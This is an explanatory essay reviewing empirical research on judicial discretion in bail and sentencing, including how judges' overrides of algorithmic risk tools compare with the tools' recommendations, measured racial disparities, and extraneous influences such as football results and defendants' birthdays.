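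The invented judges show how much the test's result depends on which aims the researcher permits. Brooks releases high-risk defendants under 25, half of whom commit misconduct, and jails medium-risk older defendants, 30 per cent of whom would do so if released. If the researcher lets only race affect a judge's aims, Brooks fails. If age is permitted too, the test compares defendants only within each age group, and he passes. But a judge who favours defendants with a sick parent at home fails either way if the parent's illness wasn't recorded, because the test assumes that unrecorded facts affect only a judge's estimate of risk. Some of the 20 per cent could be merciful in that way. To explain all of them, though, their mercy would have to favour risky defendants so strongly that whole groups with higher risk were released ahead of groups with lower risk.

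Rambachan also simulated handing decisions to an algorithm, and scored the results by a weighted average of the rate at which released defendants missed court and the share of defendants in jail, assuming the worst about outcomes that nobody observed. Replacing judges only where they had made provable mistakes, at the two ends of the risk scale, never did worse than the judges and did up to 20 per cent better. Replacing them in every case gave mixed results, and did up to 25 per cent worse than the judges for some choices of how much weight to give missed court dates relative to jail.

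Part of the reason is that those weights, like a tool's cut-off, are a policy choice. Judges' decisions are also probably more useful in the middle of the scale, where the recorded facts leave the most doubt and a few minutes of hearing the lawyers might add something. The result suggests that judges' departures from a forecast vary in quality. It also suggests that discretion should be removed, if at all, where the risk is clearest, though those are also the cases where a judge who frees someone anyway might most need to be doing so deliberately.

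### The predicted judge

To find out what judges were adding, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict judges' decisions. It used past decisions to estimate how likely a judge was to release a defendant with a given charge, record and age, and had no data on who later missed court. The researchers then used this model, which they called the predicted judge, to decide whom to release. It started with the defendants judges were most likely to release and continued until it had released enough.

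The predicted judge did better than the real judges, even though it had only their behaviour to learn from. A small example shows how. Suppose the erratic Judge Cole has some feel for risk. He releases all 60 low-risk defendants, 15 of the 20 medium-risk ones and 5 of the 20 high-risk ones, but which medium-risk and high-risk defendants he releases depends on his mood. On average, 13 of the 80 people he releases commit misconduct. A model of Cole learns how often he releases each group. If it has to release 80 people, it picks the groups he releases most often, which means everyone at low and medium risk. On average, 12 of them commit misconduct, one fewer than under Cole, because the model follows his general pattern without the variation caused by his moods.

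Psychologists have known about this effect for decades. In 1971, Robyn Dawes reported that a simple model of a university admissions committee predicted students' success better than the committee did.

Each real decision combines what judges usually do with such a case and whatever was different on the day. Removing the second part made the decisions better, but it would have made them worse if that part had consisted mainly of useful private information. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the things judges respond to and the data leave out, such as a mood or something striking about the defendant, add more noise than knowledge. Judges may well have picked up some useful facts in the courtroom but lost the benefit by also reacting to irrelevant things.

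The result rules out some kinds of mercy as an explanation, but not all. If judges were lenient by a rule that the data could express, such as always giving people under 25 another chance, a model trained to predict their decisions would have learned the rule and released the same people, with the same misconduct. That kind of leniency therefore can't explain why the model did better than the judges.

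The imitation's better results don't rule out that Cole showed mercy for reasons nobody wrote down. If he were responding to defendants' sick parents at home rather than to his own moods, and the parents made no difference to risk, the imitation would still outperform him. His unrecorded reasons could also include discrimination. An imitation that isn't given defendants' race would reproduce racial favouritism only to the extent that it shows up in their records and charges.

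The experiment therefore supports the claim that the unrecorded factors in judges' decisions didn't, on the whole, help them predict, but it doesn't establish that those factors were just noise. Identifying them would require recording more of what the judges saw.

### What a photograph reveals

Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, two of the researchers on the New York study, had an algorithm predict whom judges would jail using only the pixels of police booking photographs from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina (*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, 2024). The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions, which is the part that a model with all the available data can forecast. A good deal of what judges do remains unpredictable, so this doesn't mean that faces decide half of all bail cases.

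The algorithm seems to have drawn on more in the pictures than race, age or sex. In *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, an earlier version of the work, the photograph remained highly predictive after the researchers controlled for race, skin colour and other demographic facts, along with facial features that earlier research had emphasized.

A neural network's predictions come without explanations, so Ludwig and Mullainathan needed a way to find out which facial features the predictions depended on. They generated artificial faces and gradually altered each one to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. Then they showed people the two ends of the range and asked what had changed. People identified two features that the researchers had not specified in advance. Defendants who looked well-groomed or had heavier, fuller faces were less likely to go to jail.

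These findings identify part of what was unexplained in bail decisions. Unlike a bad mood, a preference for tidy hair could affect a judge's decisions for years, always in favour of the same sort of person. No bail statute mentions grooming. If grooming has no bearing on risk, the preference counts as noise, and it could particularly harm poor or homeless defendants.

A more charitable explanation is that well-groomed defendants may be more likely to have a home and someone who expects them back, which would make appearance a weak form of private information. Appearance in the photograph may also correlate with something else that happened in court. The study shows that appearance predicts decisions, but not that judges were responding to the face itself. The finding is also hard to explain as mercy, since a compassionate judge would presumably feel at least as much for a defendant who looks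 as though he has slept outdoors.

### Reading the files of the unexplained cases

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) used case paperwork to study the same leftover part of judges' decisions. It examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, from 2020 to 2025. These hearings covered the more serious cases, because the county automatically releases most people accused of misdemeanours under its 2019 settlement. The magistrate chose between a personal bond, which costs the defendant nothing up front, and a secured bond, which requires money. Magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5 per cent of cases.

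Manchanda and colleagues looked for a short set of rules that would reproduce each magistrate's decisions. Several sets often fit equally well, so for each magistrate they collected all the simple decision trees that performed about as well as the best one. They called a decision "unexplainable" if every one of those trees predicted it incorrectly. About 18 per cent of decisions were unexplainable, ranging from 2 per cent for the most regular magistrate to 33 per cent for the least.

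The researchers then read the hearing forms for 100 of these cases and found an ordinary explanation for each. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with the boxes for both kinds of bond ticked. In others, the magistrate knew about events in another county that weren't in the data. For example, one defendant who got a personal bond had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The rest depended on details of the alleged offence. Of two men facing the same class of charge, assault on a family member, the one accused of slamming a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, while the one accused of repeatedly punching his wife and hitting their three-month-old child did not.

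Manchanda and colleagues call all of this noise, meaning that it interferes with their models. In the sense used here, only the clerical errors come close to being noise, and they are errors in the data. A magistrate who knows why someone missed court or how violent an assault was has private information. The 100 files give a much more favorable picture of unexplained decisions than the predicted judge does.

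Both results may be right. The Harris County study has no data on what defendants did after release, so it can show that magistrates had reasons but not that those reasons predicted anything. A brutal set of facts might lead a magistrate to demand money from a man who would have come to court every time. This would be the same mistake New York judges made about serious charges, but based on the details of the case rather than the charge. The forms are also the magistrates' own explanations. Most bail files contain some detail that could justify either decision, and a magistrate swayed by something else, such as the defendant's manner, would be unlikely to write it down.

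After setting the unexplainable cases aside, Manchanda and colleagues could describe most magistrates' decisions with a tree of no more than five questions in a row. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions. That figure overstates how well the trees fit, because the researchers had already removed the cases that similar trees could not fit. Before they did so, the best simple model for each magistrate matched between about 60 and 99 per cent of decisions. Some magistrates decide by something close to a formula, and others don't. For one magistrate, even a tree so detailed that it fitted chance patterns in the data missed 23 per cent of the remaining decisions.

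The formulas also differed from one magistrate to the next. Age mattered for all 21 and the number of earlier warrants for 19, but the other important variables varied more. Being Black was among the fifteen most important variables for 12 of the magistrates, though importance in a model doesn't establish that race itself changed any decision. When Manchanda and colleagues paired similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time.

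They compare the second figure with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, which isn't quite the right benchmark. Magistrates refused a personal bond so often that two cases drawn at random from the full set would have the same outcome about 71 per cent of the time. The paired comparison sampled cases differently, so the 71 per cent doesn't apply directly to it either, but comparing 76 with 55 is safer than comparing either with 50. Removing the unexplainable cases first will also have made each magistrate look more consistent than they were.

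The most telling disagreement was over defendants aged 24 or under, for whom the models of two magistrates produced opposite results in 94 per cent of cases. One magistrate may have consistently seen youth as a reason for patience and the other as a reason for caution, but the difference between them still counts as noise.

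## Racial disparities and stray influences in judges' decisions

Judges who override a tool bring the same habits to a case as judges who never had one. Two Harris County magistrates who disagree about defendants under 25 may each be acting on a principle. But researchers have also measured unequal treatment of Black and white defendants and longer sentences after football matches, and it is harder to find a principle behind either.

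### The release gap in New York City

Arnold and colleagues started with all 1,458,056 arraignments in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They dropped the cases that almost any judge would have dismissed, along with some smaller groups, which left 595,186 cases before 268 judges. The judges released 76.7 per cent of white defendants and 69.5 per cent of Black defendants. Among people who came before the same court at about the same time, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

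Some of that gap could reflect real differences in risk. By extrapolating from the more lenient judges, Arnold and colleagues estimated that 34.6 per cent of white defendants and 43.6 per cent of Black defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if all had been released. This difference explains 2.6 points of the gap. The other 4.2 points, or 62 per cent, are unwarranted, because they remain between white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. This is the lowest of their three main estimates of the unwarranted part. The other two, which extrapolate in different ways, are both 5.4 points, or 79 per cent.

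The result depends on an extrapolation. If the figure for average risk among white defendants is right, the average among Black defendants would have to reach 51.6 per cent for the unwarranted disparity to disappear. The racial difference in risk would then be 17 points, nearly twice the largest estimate.

If police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants for the same conduct, the data will overstate these defendants' risk and understate the discrimination against them. Arnold and colleagues repeated the analysis using only missed court dates, which depend less on the police, and found a similar disparity. When they counted only arrests for violent crime, the disparity was 6.8 points, so a special concern about violence doesn't explain the judges' choices.

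A more familiar method compares Black and white defendants with the same charge and criminal record, but it can hide discrimination. Suppose judges are more likely to detain defendants for a charge that Black defendants face more often, even though the charge doesn't predict whether they will return to court. Black defendants will be detained more often without good reason, but a comparison within that charge will show equal treatment. When Arnold and colleagues added such controls, their estimate fell from 4.2 points to 3.5.

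The disparity appears to be systematic. About 87 per cent of the judges released white defendants more readily than equally risky Black defendants. Judges with a large disparity in the first half of their cases also tended to have a large one in the second half, which passing moods would not explain. Disparities were smaller among newly appointed judges, more lenient judges and judges who saw a higher share of Black defendants.

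Arnold and colleagues did not compare the decisions with the checklist recommendations that the judges usually had. The disparity reflects the judges' overall use of discretion, including overrides, so it could have arisen when they departed from the checklist, when they followed it, or both.

### Prejudice and statistical discrimination

To find out where the disparity came from, Arnold and colleagues built a model of how a judge decides. In the model, the judge gets an imprecise signal of how a defendant would behave, combines it with the average risk for defendants of that race, and releases anyone whose estimated risk is below a cut-off. Both the cut-off and the precision of the signal may differ by race.

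The model's estimates suggest racial bias, meaning either prejudice or a false stereotype. Among defendants whom judges were only just willing to release, about 65 per cent of white defendants would commit misconduct by its estimates, compared with about 58 per cent of Black defendants, so judges were tolerating more risk from white defendants. The difference has a standard error of 3.8 points, making its statistical significance borderline.

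The model also points to statistical discrimination, which had two opposing effects on the disparity. Black defendants' higher average risk widened it. But judges had less precise signals of individual Black defendants' risk, so they relied more on the group average. Because that average was low enough for release, they released some Black defendants whom a better-informed judge would have detained.

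The model doesn't show what share of the total disparity, 4.7 points against Black defendants, each cause explains. Ending judges' racial bias would reverse the disparity, to 4.2 points in favour of Black defendants if judges released more Black defendants, or 0.6 points if they released fewer white defendants. If judges also assessed risk equally accurately in both groups, a disparity against Black defendants would return, of 3.9 or 6.2 points depending on which group's treatment changed. Racial bias therefore matters a good deal, but a court that eliminated it could still treat equally risky people unequally.

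### Defendants on the borderline

The usual test for prejudice looks only at the riskiest defendants of each race whom a judge will release. Comparing everyone the judge releases is simpler but can mislead, as Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose a judge releases everyone with a risk below 50 per cent. If most of the white defendants she releases have a risk of 10 per cent and most of the Black defendants a risk of 30 per cent, the Black defendants will have worse outcomes on average, even though she applied one standard to all. Her standard is visible only in her decisions about defendants near 50 per cent. In data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, Simoiu and colleagues found that comparing averages gave misleading results.

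In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) studied borderline defendants in Miami and Philadelphia, those whom a stricter judge would detain but a slightly more lenient one would release. Because cases were assigned to judges effectively at random, they could compare the judges' caseloads to estimate how these defendants behaved after release. Borderline white defendants were 22.2 to 23.1 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their cases ended than borderline Black defendants. A comparison of averages in the same data suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants.

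Arnold, Dobbie and Yang think that false stereotypes are a likelier cause than hostility. Black judges showed the bias as well as white judges, and they found none against Hispanic defendants. Black defendants were over-represented among the few people at the very top of the risk scale, which can lead a hurried judge to exaggerate the danger from Black defendants in general. The bias was also larger among inexperienced judges. In Miami the judges in the study were trial judges who covered weekend bail shifts once or twice a year. (Experience did not have the same effect in New York, where new appointees had the smaller disparities.)

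### When mercy looks like prejudice

The main criticism of this test bears directly on mercy. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, set aside the difficulty of finding the borderline defendants and ask what their behaviour would reveal if researchers knew it perfectly. In their model, a judge releases a defendant of race *r* with other characteristics *v* if

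expected misconduct(*r*, *v*) ≤ *c*(*r*, *v*) + *λ*(*r*, *v*) + *β*(*r*, *v*)

The right-hand side is the most risk the judge will accept from that defendant. It is the sum of three terms: *c* is the harm the judge thinks detention would do, such as a lost job or a disrupted family; *λ* covers the judge's prediction errors and the researcher's measurement errors; and *β* is the judge's preference for one race. The test is meant to detect *β*, but researchers can learn only the sum from borderline defendants.

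For example, a judge might accept a risk of 50 per cent from parents of young children and 30 per cent from everybody else. Suppose that parents make up 80 per cent of her borderline white defendants and 40 per cent of her borderline Black defendants. The average risk at the borderline is 46 per cent for white defendants and 38 per cent for Black defendants, so she fails the test by 8 points although race played no part in her standard. This can happen even if parents are equally common among all the white and Black defendants she sees, because only the mix near her cut-offs counts. A judge who is harder on Black defendants can also pass the test in error.

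Canay and colleagues show that the test works if a judge's tolerance for risk varies only with race and with facts the researcher can also see and hold constant. That condition rules out leniency for unrecorded reasons, which would account for much of judges' mercy.

In *Correction Appendix to "Racial Bias in Bail Decisions"*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) replied that their published definition of bias was imprecise. They had meant that a judge is biased if she accepts more risk from white defendants than from Black defendants *at the margin of release*. This makes the test valid by definition, since it measures that difference. Canay and colleagues object that white and Black defendants at the margin may differ in many ways besides race. The judge who is lenient to parents would count as racially biased under the corrected definition.

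Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, offers a fuller defence of the test. Hull defines racial bias as any departure from accurate statistical discrimination, in which a judge makes accurate predictions from whatever she has noticed and applies the same cut-off to everyone. By this definition, a judge who fails the test must be biased. Hull also criticises the alternative definition because it requires researchers to specify everything the judge could have known. A fair-minded judge who forgets to ask a useful question would violate Canay and colleagues' condition but would rightly pass the test.

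Hull accepts, however, that judges could fail the test because of hostility, mistaken beliefs or the pursuit of some other aim. That is a large concession on the question of mercy, because the other aim could be kindness to parents, which "racial bias" describes poorly. Mercy alone is still an unlikely explanation for Miami and Philadelphia. To produce a 22-point gap without applying different standards by race, at least some judges would have to accept risks 22 points higher from defendants they favoured than from others, and the favoured defendants in borderline cases would have to be overwhelmingly white.

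In the New York results, the split between racial bias and statistical discrimination comes from a model in which each judge has one cut-off per race, so unrecorded mercy could account for some of what is counted as bias. The invented judge's 8 points are about the size of the gap estimated with the model. The 4.2-point disparity itself, however, doesn't depend on any account of how judges think. Sympathy for defendants with steady jobs could be one cause of it if white defendants had such jobs more often, but equally risky Black defendants would still have gone to jail more often.

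### Football, the previous case and lunch

Other influences on judges have no connection with the defendant. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, compared juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. In the week after the team lost a game it had been expected to win, judges gave sentences about 35 days longer. Unexpected wins had no effect. The increase came from judges who had earned their undergraduate degrees at the university, which makes disappointment a more convincing explanation than a coincidence in the court calendar. The longer sentences fell mainly on Black defendants.

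A judge's previous decision can also affect the next one. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had just approved the one before, though the merits of successive applications should be unrelated. The researchers attribute this mainly to people's mistaken expectation that random sequences will alternate more than they do, which makes a judge feel that a bad case is due after a few good ones. Experienced judges were less prone to this mistake.

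Both effects are modest, but a better-known study reported a much larger one. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. Many people took this as proof that hunger makes judges harsher.

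But the cases were not heard in random order. *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) found that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers, who seldom win parole, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to show that sensible scheduling could produce much of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will finish the session with refusals. Hunger may affect judges, but the Danziger study is weak evidence that it does and can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

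None of this research concerns bail or measures departures from a tool's recommendation. A recommendation might reduce the effect of a judge's disappointment, or it might give the judge another way to act on it, by accepting harsh recommendations that week and overriding lenient ones. An average over all cases can't show which happens, because mood probably matters most in close cases, and those may or may not be the ones in which judges override.

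### Birthdays

Chen and Philippe (2023), in *Clash of Norms*, found a stray influence that, unlike football and case order, gives reason to think that judges were being kind. Across about 5 million decisions in France and the United States, judges were more lenient to defendants whose hearings fell on their birthdays. Sentences were around 3 per cent shorter in France and 15 per cent shorter in New Orleans. In American federal courts, which state sentences in months and sometimes additional days, only the number of days changed. It fell by a third, which is a very small reduction in most federal sentences. Defendants sentenced the day before or after their birthdays got no such benefit.

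Leniency on a defendant's birthday may well come from a good feeling. A date of birth on a file can remind a judge that the defendant is a person with a life outside the case, which is close to the attention Nussbaum asks of a merciful judge. But who received that attention depended on the court calendar. Two people with the same record who committed the same crime together could get different sentences because one of them turned 30 on the day of the hearing. Under Murphy's definition, mercy requires a moral reason to reduce a sentence, and a birthday is not one, since it has no bearing on what the defendant did, how much prison would hurt or what their family needs.

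If a tool had recommended a sentence in such a case, the birthday reduction would appear in the data as a lenient override. The judge might sincerely call it compassion. A researcher who didn't know the defendant's date of birth would see only unexplained variation, and the person sentenced the next morning would have no recorded override.

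## Overrides compared with the algorithm in one large city

Measuring the effect of overrides requires a court where judges see a recommendation, often reject it, and take cases by rota. Angelova and colleagues found one in a large mid-Atlantic city that has given its bail judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. They studied 37,855 bail hearings before 62 judges between October 2016, when the city adopted a new version of its tool, and March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted its use. Their 2023 working paper gives the detailed figures. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main finding, that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better.

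### What the judge sees

The judge gets a written report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation that follows automatically from them. The tool recommends detention for defendants with a new-arrest score of 6, whatever their other score is, which is about 16 per cent of defendants. It recommends release for everyone else, with no conditions at the lowest scores and phone or in-person check-ins at the rest. It never recommends money bail.

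The report lists the facts behind the scores, such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of prior arrests. It also includes information the formula does not use, including race, sex, address, telephone number and a description of the charges. A pretrial services officer can note aggravating factors and, with a supervisor's approval, advise the judge to override the tool. Officers did so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. In one sample report, the recommendation based on the scores was release with in-person check-ins. The defendant was homeless and accused of endangering children. The officer recommended a harsher option, citing a threat to others, signs of mental illness and a similar pending case.

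Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing begins. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes. The judge seldom asks a question, the prosecutor is almost never there, and the public defender adds little. A judge who has already decided can't have been moved by a defendant's remorse or put off by his manner. Researchers can read most of what the judge knew, because it is in written records.

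The algorithm's recommendation influences judges. Defendants just above and just below the cut-off differ little in risk, but the release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

### More harsh overrides than lenient ones

| | Tool recommended detention | Tool recommended release |
|---|---|---|
| Judge followed the advice | 2,721 detained | 28,208 released |
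| Judge overrode it | 3,142 released (lenient) | 3,784 detained (harsh) |
| Override rate | 54% | 12% |

On balance, the judges detained 642 more people than the algorithm recommended. The override rates alone suggest that the judges were merciful, since they rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain and only about one in eight of the recommendations to release. But recommendations to release were more than five times as common, so harsh overrides made up 55 per cent of the total.

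Even these figures make the judges look better than they should, because Angelova and colleagues count anyone who got out before the case ended as released, and anyone who couldn't pay money bail as detained. Of the defendants who received lenient overrides, 82 per cent got out on money bail. Some judges may have chosen an amount the defendant could pay. Others may have meant to keep the defendant in jail, but a relative found the money. Only 17 per cent, or around 530 people in nearly three and a half years, were released without money bail.

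The count of harsh overrides also leaves out money bail. About 9,000 of the 28,208 defendants who got out as the tool advised had to post it. Those were harsh overrides too, so the true number is closer to 12,800. Judges could also be more lenient than a release recommendation by dropping the check-ins. This happened at most about 3,100 times, because only that many of the defendants recommended for release got out with no conditions.

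Whether lenient overrides slightly outnumber harsh ones depends on which hearings a researcher includes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), by the same researchers, uses 38,953 hearings from November 2016 to July 2019, apparently from the same court. The appendix reports that judges released 67 per cent of the defendants whom the tool would have detained. That works out at lenient overrides in about 13 per cent of all cases and harsh ones in about 10 per cent. The two samples are not alike, since 43 per cent of these defendants were already on pretrial release for another charge, against 32 per cent in the main study.

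Defendants whom judges detained against the tool's advice were more likely to be homeless than those released in line with it (13 per cent compared with 3 per cent). They were also more than twice as likely to have no telephone number and almost three times as likely to be on probation or parole.

In 31 per cent of the harsh overrides, the judge was following a pretrial officer's advice to override the tool. Officers advised overrides for roughly 2,900 defendants whom the tool would have released, but judges released about 1,700 of them anyway. Rejecting an officer's call for detention may well be lenient, but in a count of overrides it appears only as agreement with the algorithm.

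### Worse than the algorithm, and perhaps worse than chance

Among the defendants who got out, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again. At equal release rates, the judges' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, with a standard error of 0.5. Angelova and colleagues put the difference at about 300 offences a year. The tool achieved this with a simple points system. A gradient-boosted model like the one built for New York would have cut misconduct by only another 0.4 points. (A randomized trial in a Wisconsin court found no such advantage for the algorithm.)

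About six judges, or 10 per cent, did better than the algorithm. The standard error on that share is 6 percentage points, so the true number could be close to zero or as high as about fourteen.

Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with a lottery that released the same number of defendants at random, and estimated that 69 per cent of judges did worse than the lottery. This result is much less damning than it sounds, because when more than four in five defendants are released, even a good forecast can't improve much on chance. The lottery's misconduct rate would equal the average for all defendants, an estimated 14.7 per cent. Releasing exactly the people the tool recommends would give a rate of 13.8 per cent. A judge whose rate is only a point or so higher than the algorithm's therefore also does worse than the lottery.

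The lottery result also depends heavily on how the researchers measure misconduct and estimate the missing outcomes:

| Version of the comparison | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Extrapolation that allows a curve | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
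| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |

In every version, at least three quarters of the judges do worse than the algorithm. The share who do worse than a lottery ranges from 20 to 92 per cent, depending on the version. The study provides good evidence that most of these judges would have predicted better by following the algorithm, but much weaker evidence that they would have done better by using a lottery.

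By the same estimates, releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 to 14.7 per cent. Of 1,000 typical defendants, the judges release 828, and about 132 of those commit misconduct. If the judges released all 1,000, about 147 would. The 172 extra people would add only 15 incidents, a rate of 9 per cent, which brings the average down. On this estimate, the people the judges detained were less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released. But the estimate is rough. Given its margin of error, the 172 extra releases could plausibly produce anything from no additional incidents to about 35, and at the upper end the detained people would have been the riskier group.

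Even so, another pattern supports the same conclusion. In this city, judges who released more people didn't have higher misconduct rates at all. If judges released people in order of risk, starting with the lowest, those who released more would see higher misconduct rates, as the invented Judge Adams did.

Money bail may be one reason. A low-risk defendant with no savings may stay in jail while a high-risk defendant whose family can pay gets out. Once the amount is set, the judge's view of their risk has little effect on who is released. Both outcomes still make the judge look worse at predicting risk in the statistics. Angelova and colleagues assume, as earlier researchers did, that judges set high bail to detain defendants and low bail to release them. But the judges had to guess what defendants could afford, because neither the tool nor the report covered their finances.

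### What the better judges do differently

Six judges are too few to study as a group, so Angelova and colleagues set a looser standard. They classed 19 judges as high-skill because the estimated probability that each had done worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so a judge who had probably done worse could still qualify. These 19 had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's on average, while the other 43 were 3.5 points above it. Sorting judges by their results and then averaging the same results exaggerates the difference. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after an adjustment for chance, so luck doesn't explain all of the difference.

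The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. They released about the same share of defendants at each score and gave similar weight to the facts in the formula. A court could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides.

Angelova and colleagues then built a model of each group's habits, like the predicted judge in the New York study. The two models performed almost identically. The high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.7 points lower than their model's, while the rest had rates 2.8 points higher than their model's. So whatever the judges were responding to beyond the recorded facts helped the high-skill judges and hurt the rest. In New York, where researchers looked at all the judges together, responding to such things hurt on average.

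It is harder to say what the better judges knew. The two groups weighed parts of the report differently. An out-of-state address lowered a defendant's chance of release by 9 percentage points with the weaker judges and 3 with the better ones, though it is a poor predictor of risk. The weaker judges also gave less weight to a charge of violence against an adult, which is a better predictor. But when Angelova and colleagues added such details to the models, along with homelessness and the officer's advice, these explained almost none of the better judges' advantage. The judges mostly decided from the report, so the better ones may have made good use of something in it that nobody coded, such as the particulars of the alleged offence.

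The better judges also set different conditions. At the same risk score, they were 9.9 points less likely to set money bail, but 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, 9.3 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, and 7.2 points more likely to forbid contact with the alleged victim. Angelova and colleagues treat these choices as a use of private information, since a judge has to know something about a defendant's addiction to order treatment for it. But treatment and supervision may also keep people out of trouble, in which case some of the better judges' success came from changing what defendants did after release rather than from picking safer people to release.

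According to Angelova and colleagues, the weaker judges had particular trouble with money bail, but this finding is less certain. Defendants released on money bail by the weaker judges had a misconduct rate 4.6 percentage points higher than defendants with the same score released on money bail by the better judges. Among defendants released without money bail, the difference was 2.9 points. Chance could easily have produced the gap between those two figures.

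### After a violent case

After a judge in the city heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, that judge's release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts before returning to normal. Such cases are rare and have almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk, and usually a different judge had released the person.

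The drop came from the weaker judges, whose release rate fell by an average of 5.6 points. The better judges' rate hardly changed, though the difference between the groups is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, shows the weaker judges' release rate down about 12 points at its lowest, in the second shift after the case.

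The probability of release fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Among low-risk defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, the rate of harsh overrides rose by 10.6 points for non-white defendants but did not rise for white defendants. The extra detentions produced no visible gain in safety, since the misconduct rate among the defendants judges still released stayed about the same.

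This is the clearest evidence that the same event can be both noise and discrimination. A shock unrelated to the defendant makes the judge harsher for a few days, which is noise. Because the harshness falls on one racial group, it is also an unwarranted disparity, unless that group has suddenly become more dangerous. The football defeats in Louisiana had a similarly unequal effect. In this city, the algorithm's recommendation to release defendants did not protect them from the harsher treatment.

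### What the judges reported

Between May 2021 and January 2022, 28 of the 62 judges answered a survey about how much weight they gave to 19 factors when deciding whether to set money bail, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eleven belonged to the high-skill group and 17 did not. Angelova and colleagues recorded whether each judge gave a factor more than the median weight:

| Factor | High-skill judges | Other judges |
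|---|---|---|
| Defendant's race | 0% | 12% |
| Defendant's gender | 9% | 35% |
| Mental health | 64% | 24% |
| Substance abuse | 91% | 59% |
| Financial resources | 73% | 35% |
| Whether the defendant is a parent | 64% | 65% |

The better judges paid more attention to mental health, addiction and money, which fits the conditions they set in court. The figures on race deserve less emphasis than they have received. Angelova and colleagues stress race as the demographic factor that separates the groups, but 12 per cent of 17 judges is two people, and the groups differ more over gender. Most of the judges rated race 1 or 2 out of 5, so even an above-median rating could be low. Judges who did use race might also have been reluctant to admit it to researchers.

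Judges' experience, sex, race, party, law degree and time as a prosecutor made no clear difference to their performance, but having been a police officer did. Former officers were 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and their misconduct rates compared with the algorithm's were 2.5 points worse than other judges'. Inquest's *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue* reports that judges with law-enforcement backgrounds are more likely to order detention and set high bail. That finding concerns harshness, but the former officers in this city also seem to have ranked defendants badly.

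### Accuracy and racial fairness

A judge might accept some extra misconduct to treat racial groups more equally. To check, Angelova and colleagues estimated the unwarranted disparity between white and non-white defendants for each judge and for the algorithm. About two thirds of the judges had a larger disparity than the algorithm at the same release rate, and a third had a smaller one.

The judges who predicted well also tended to be fairer. Each additional point of disparity went with a 16-point lower chance of belonging to the high-skill group. But that relationship disappears when the researchers measure skill by the size of each judge's gap instead of by two categories, so it is unclear whether accuracy and fairness go together across all the judges. With either measure, there is no sign that the less accurate judges were trading accuracy for fairness.

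### Could the overrides be mercy?

Judge Brooks, the invented judge who couldn't bring himself to jail young people, looked like a poor predictor until the comparison was confined to defendants of similar age. Angelova and colleagues ran that test on the real judges:

| Defendants compared | Judges worse than the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Aged 25 or younger | 84% |
| Aged 26 or older | 90% |
| White | 92% |
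| Non-white | 80% |
| Twelve or fewer years of schooling | 94% |
| More than twelve years | 74% |
| Facing a felony charge | 78% |
| Facing a lesser charge | 81% |

The judges did badly in every group, so a simple preference for the young, the less educated or people facing minor charges can't be the main explanation. The raw figures also show no preference for the young, since defendants with a detention recommendation averaged 33 years old whether judges released or held them.

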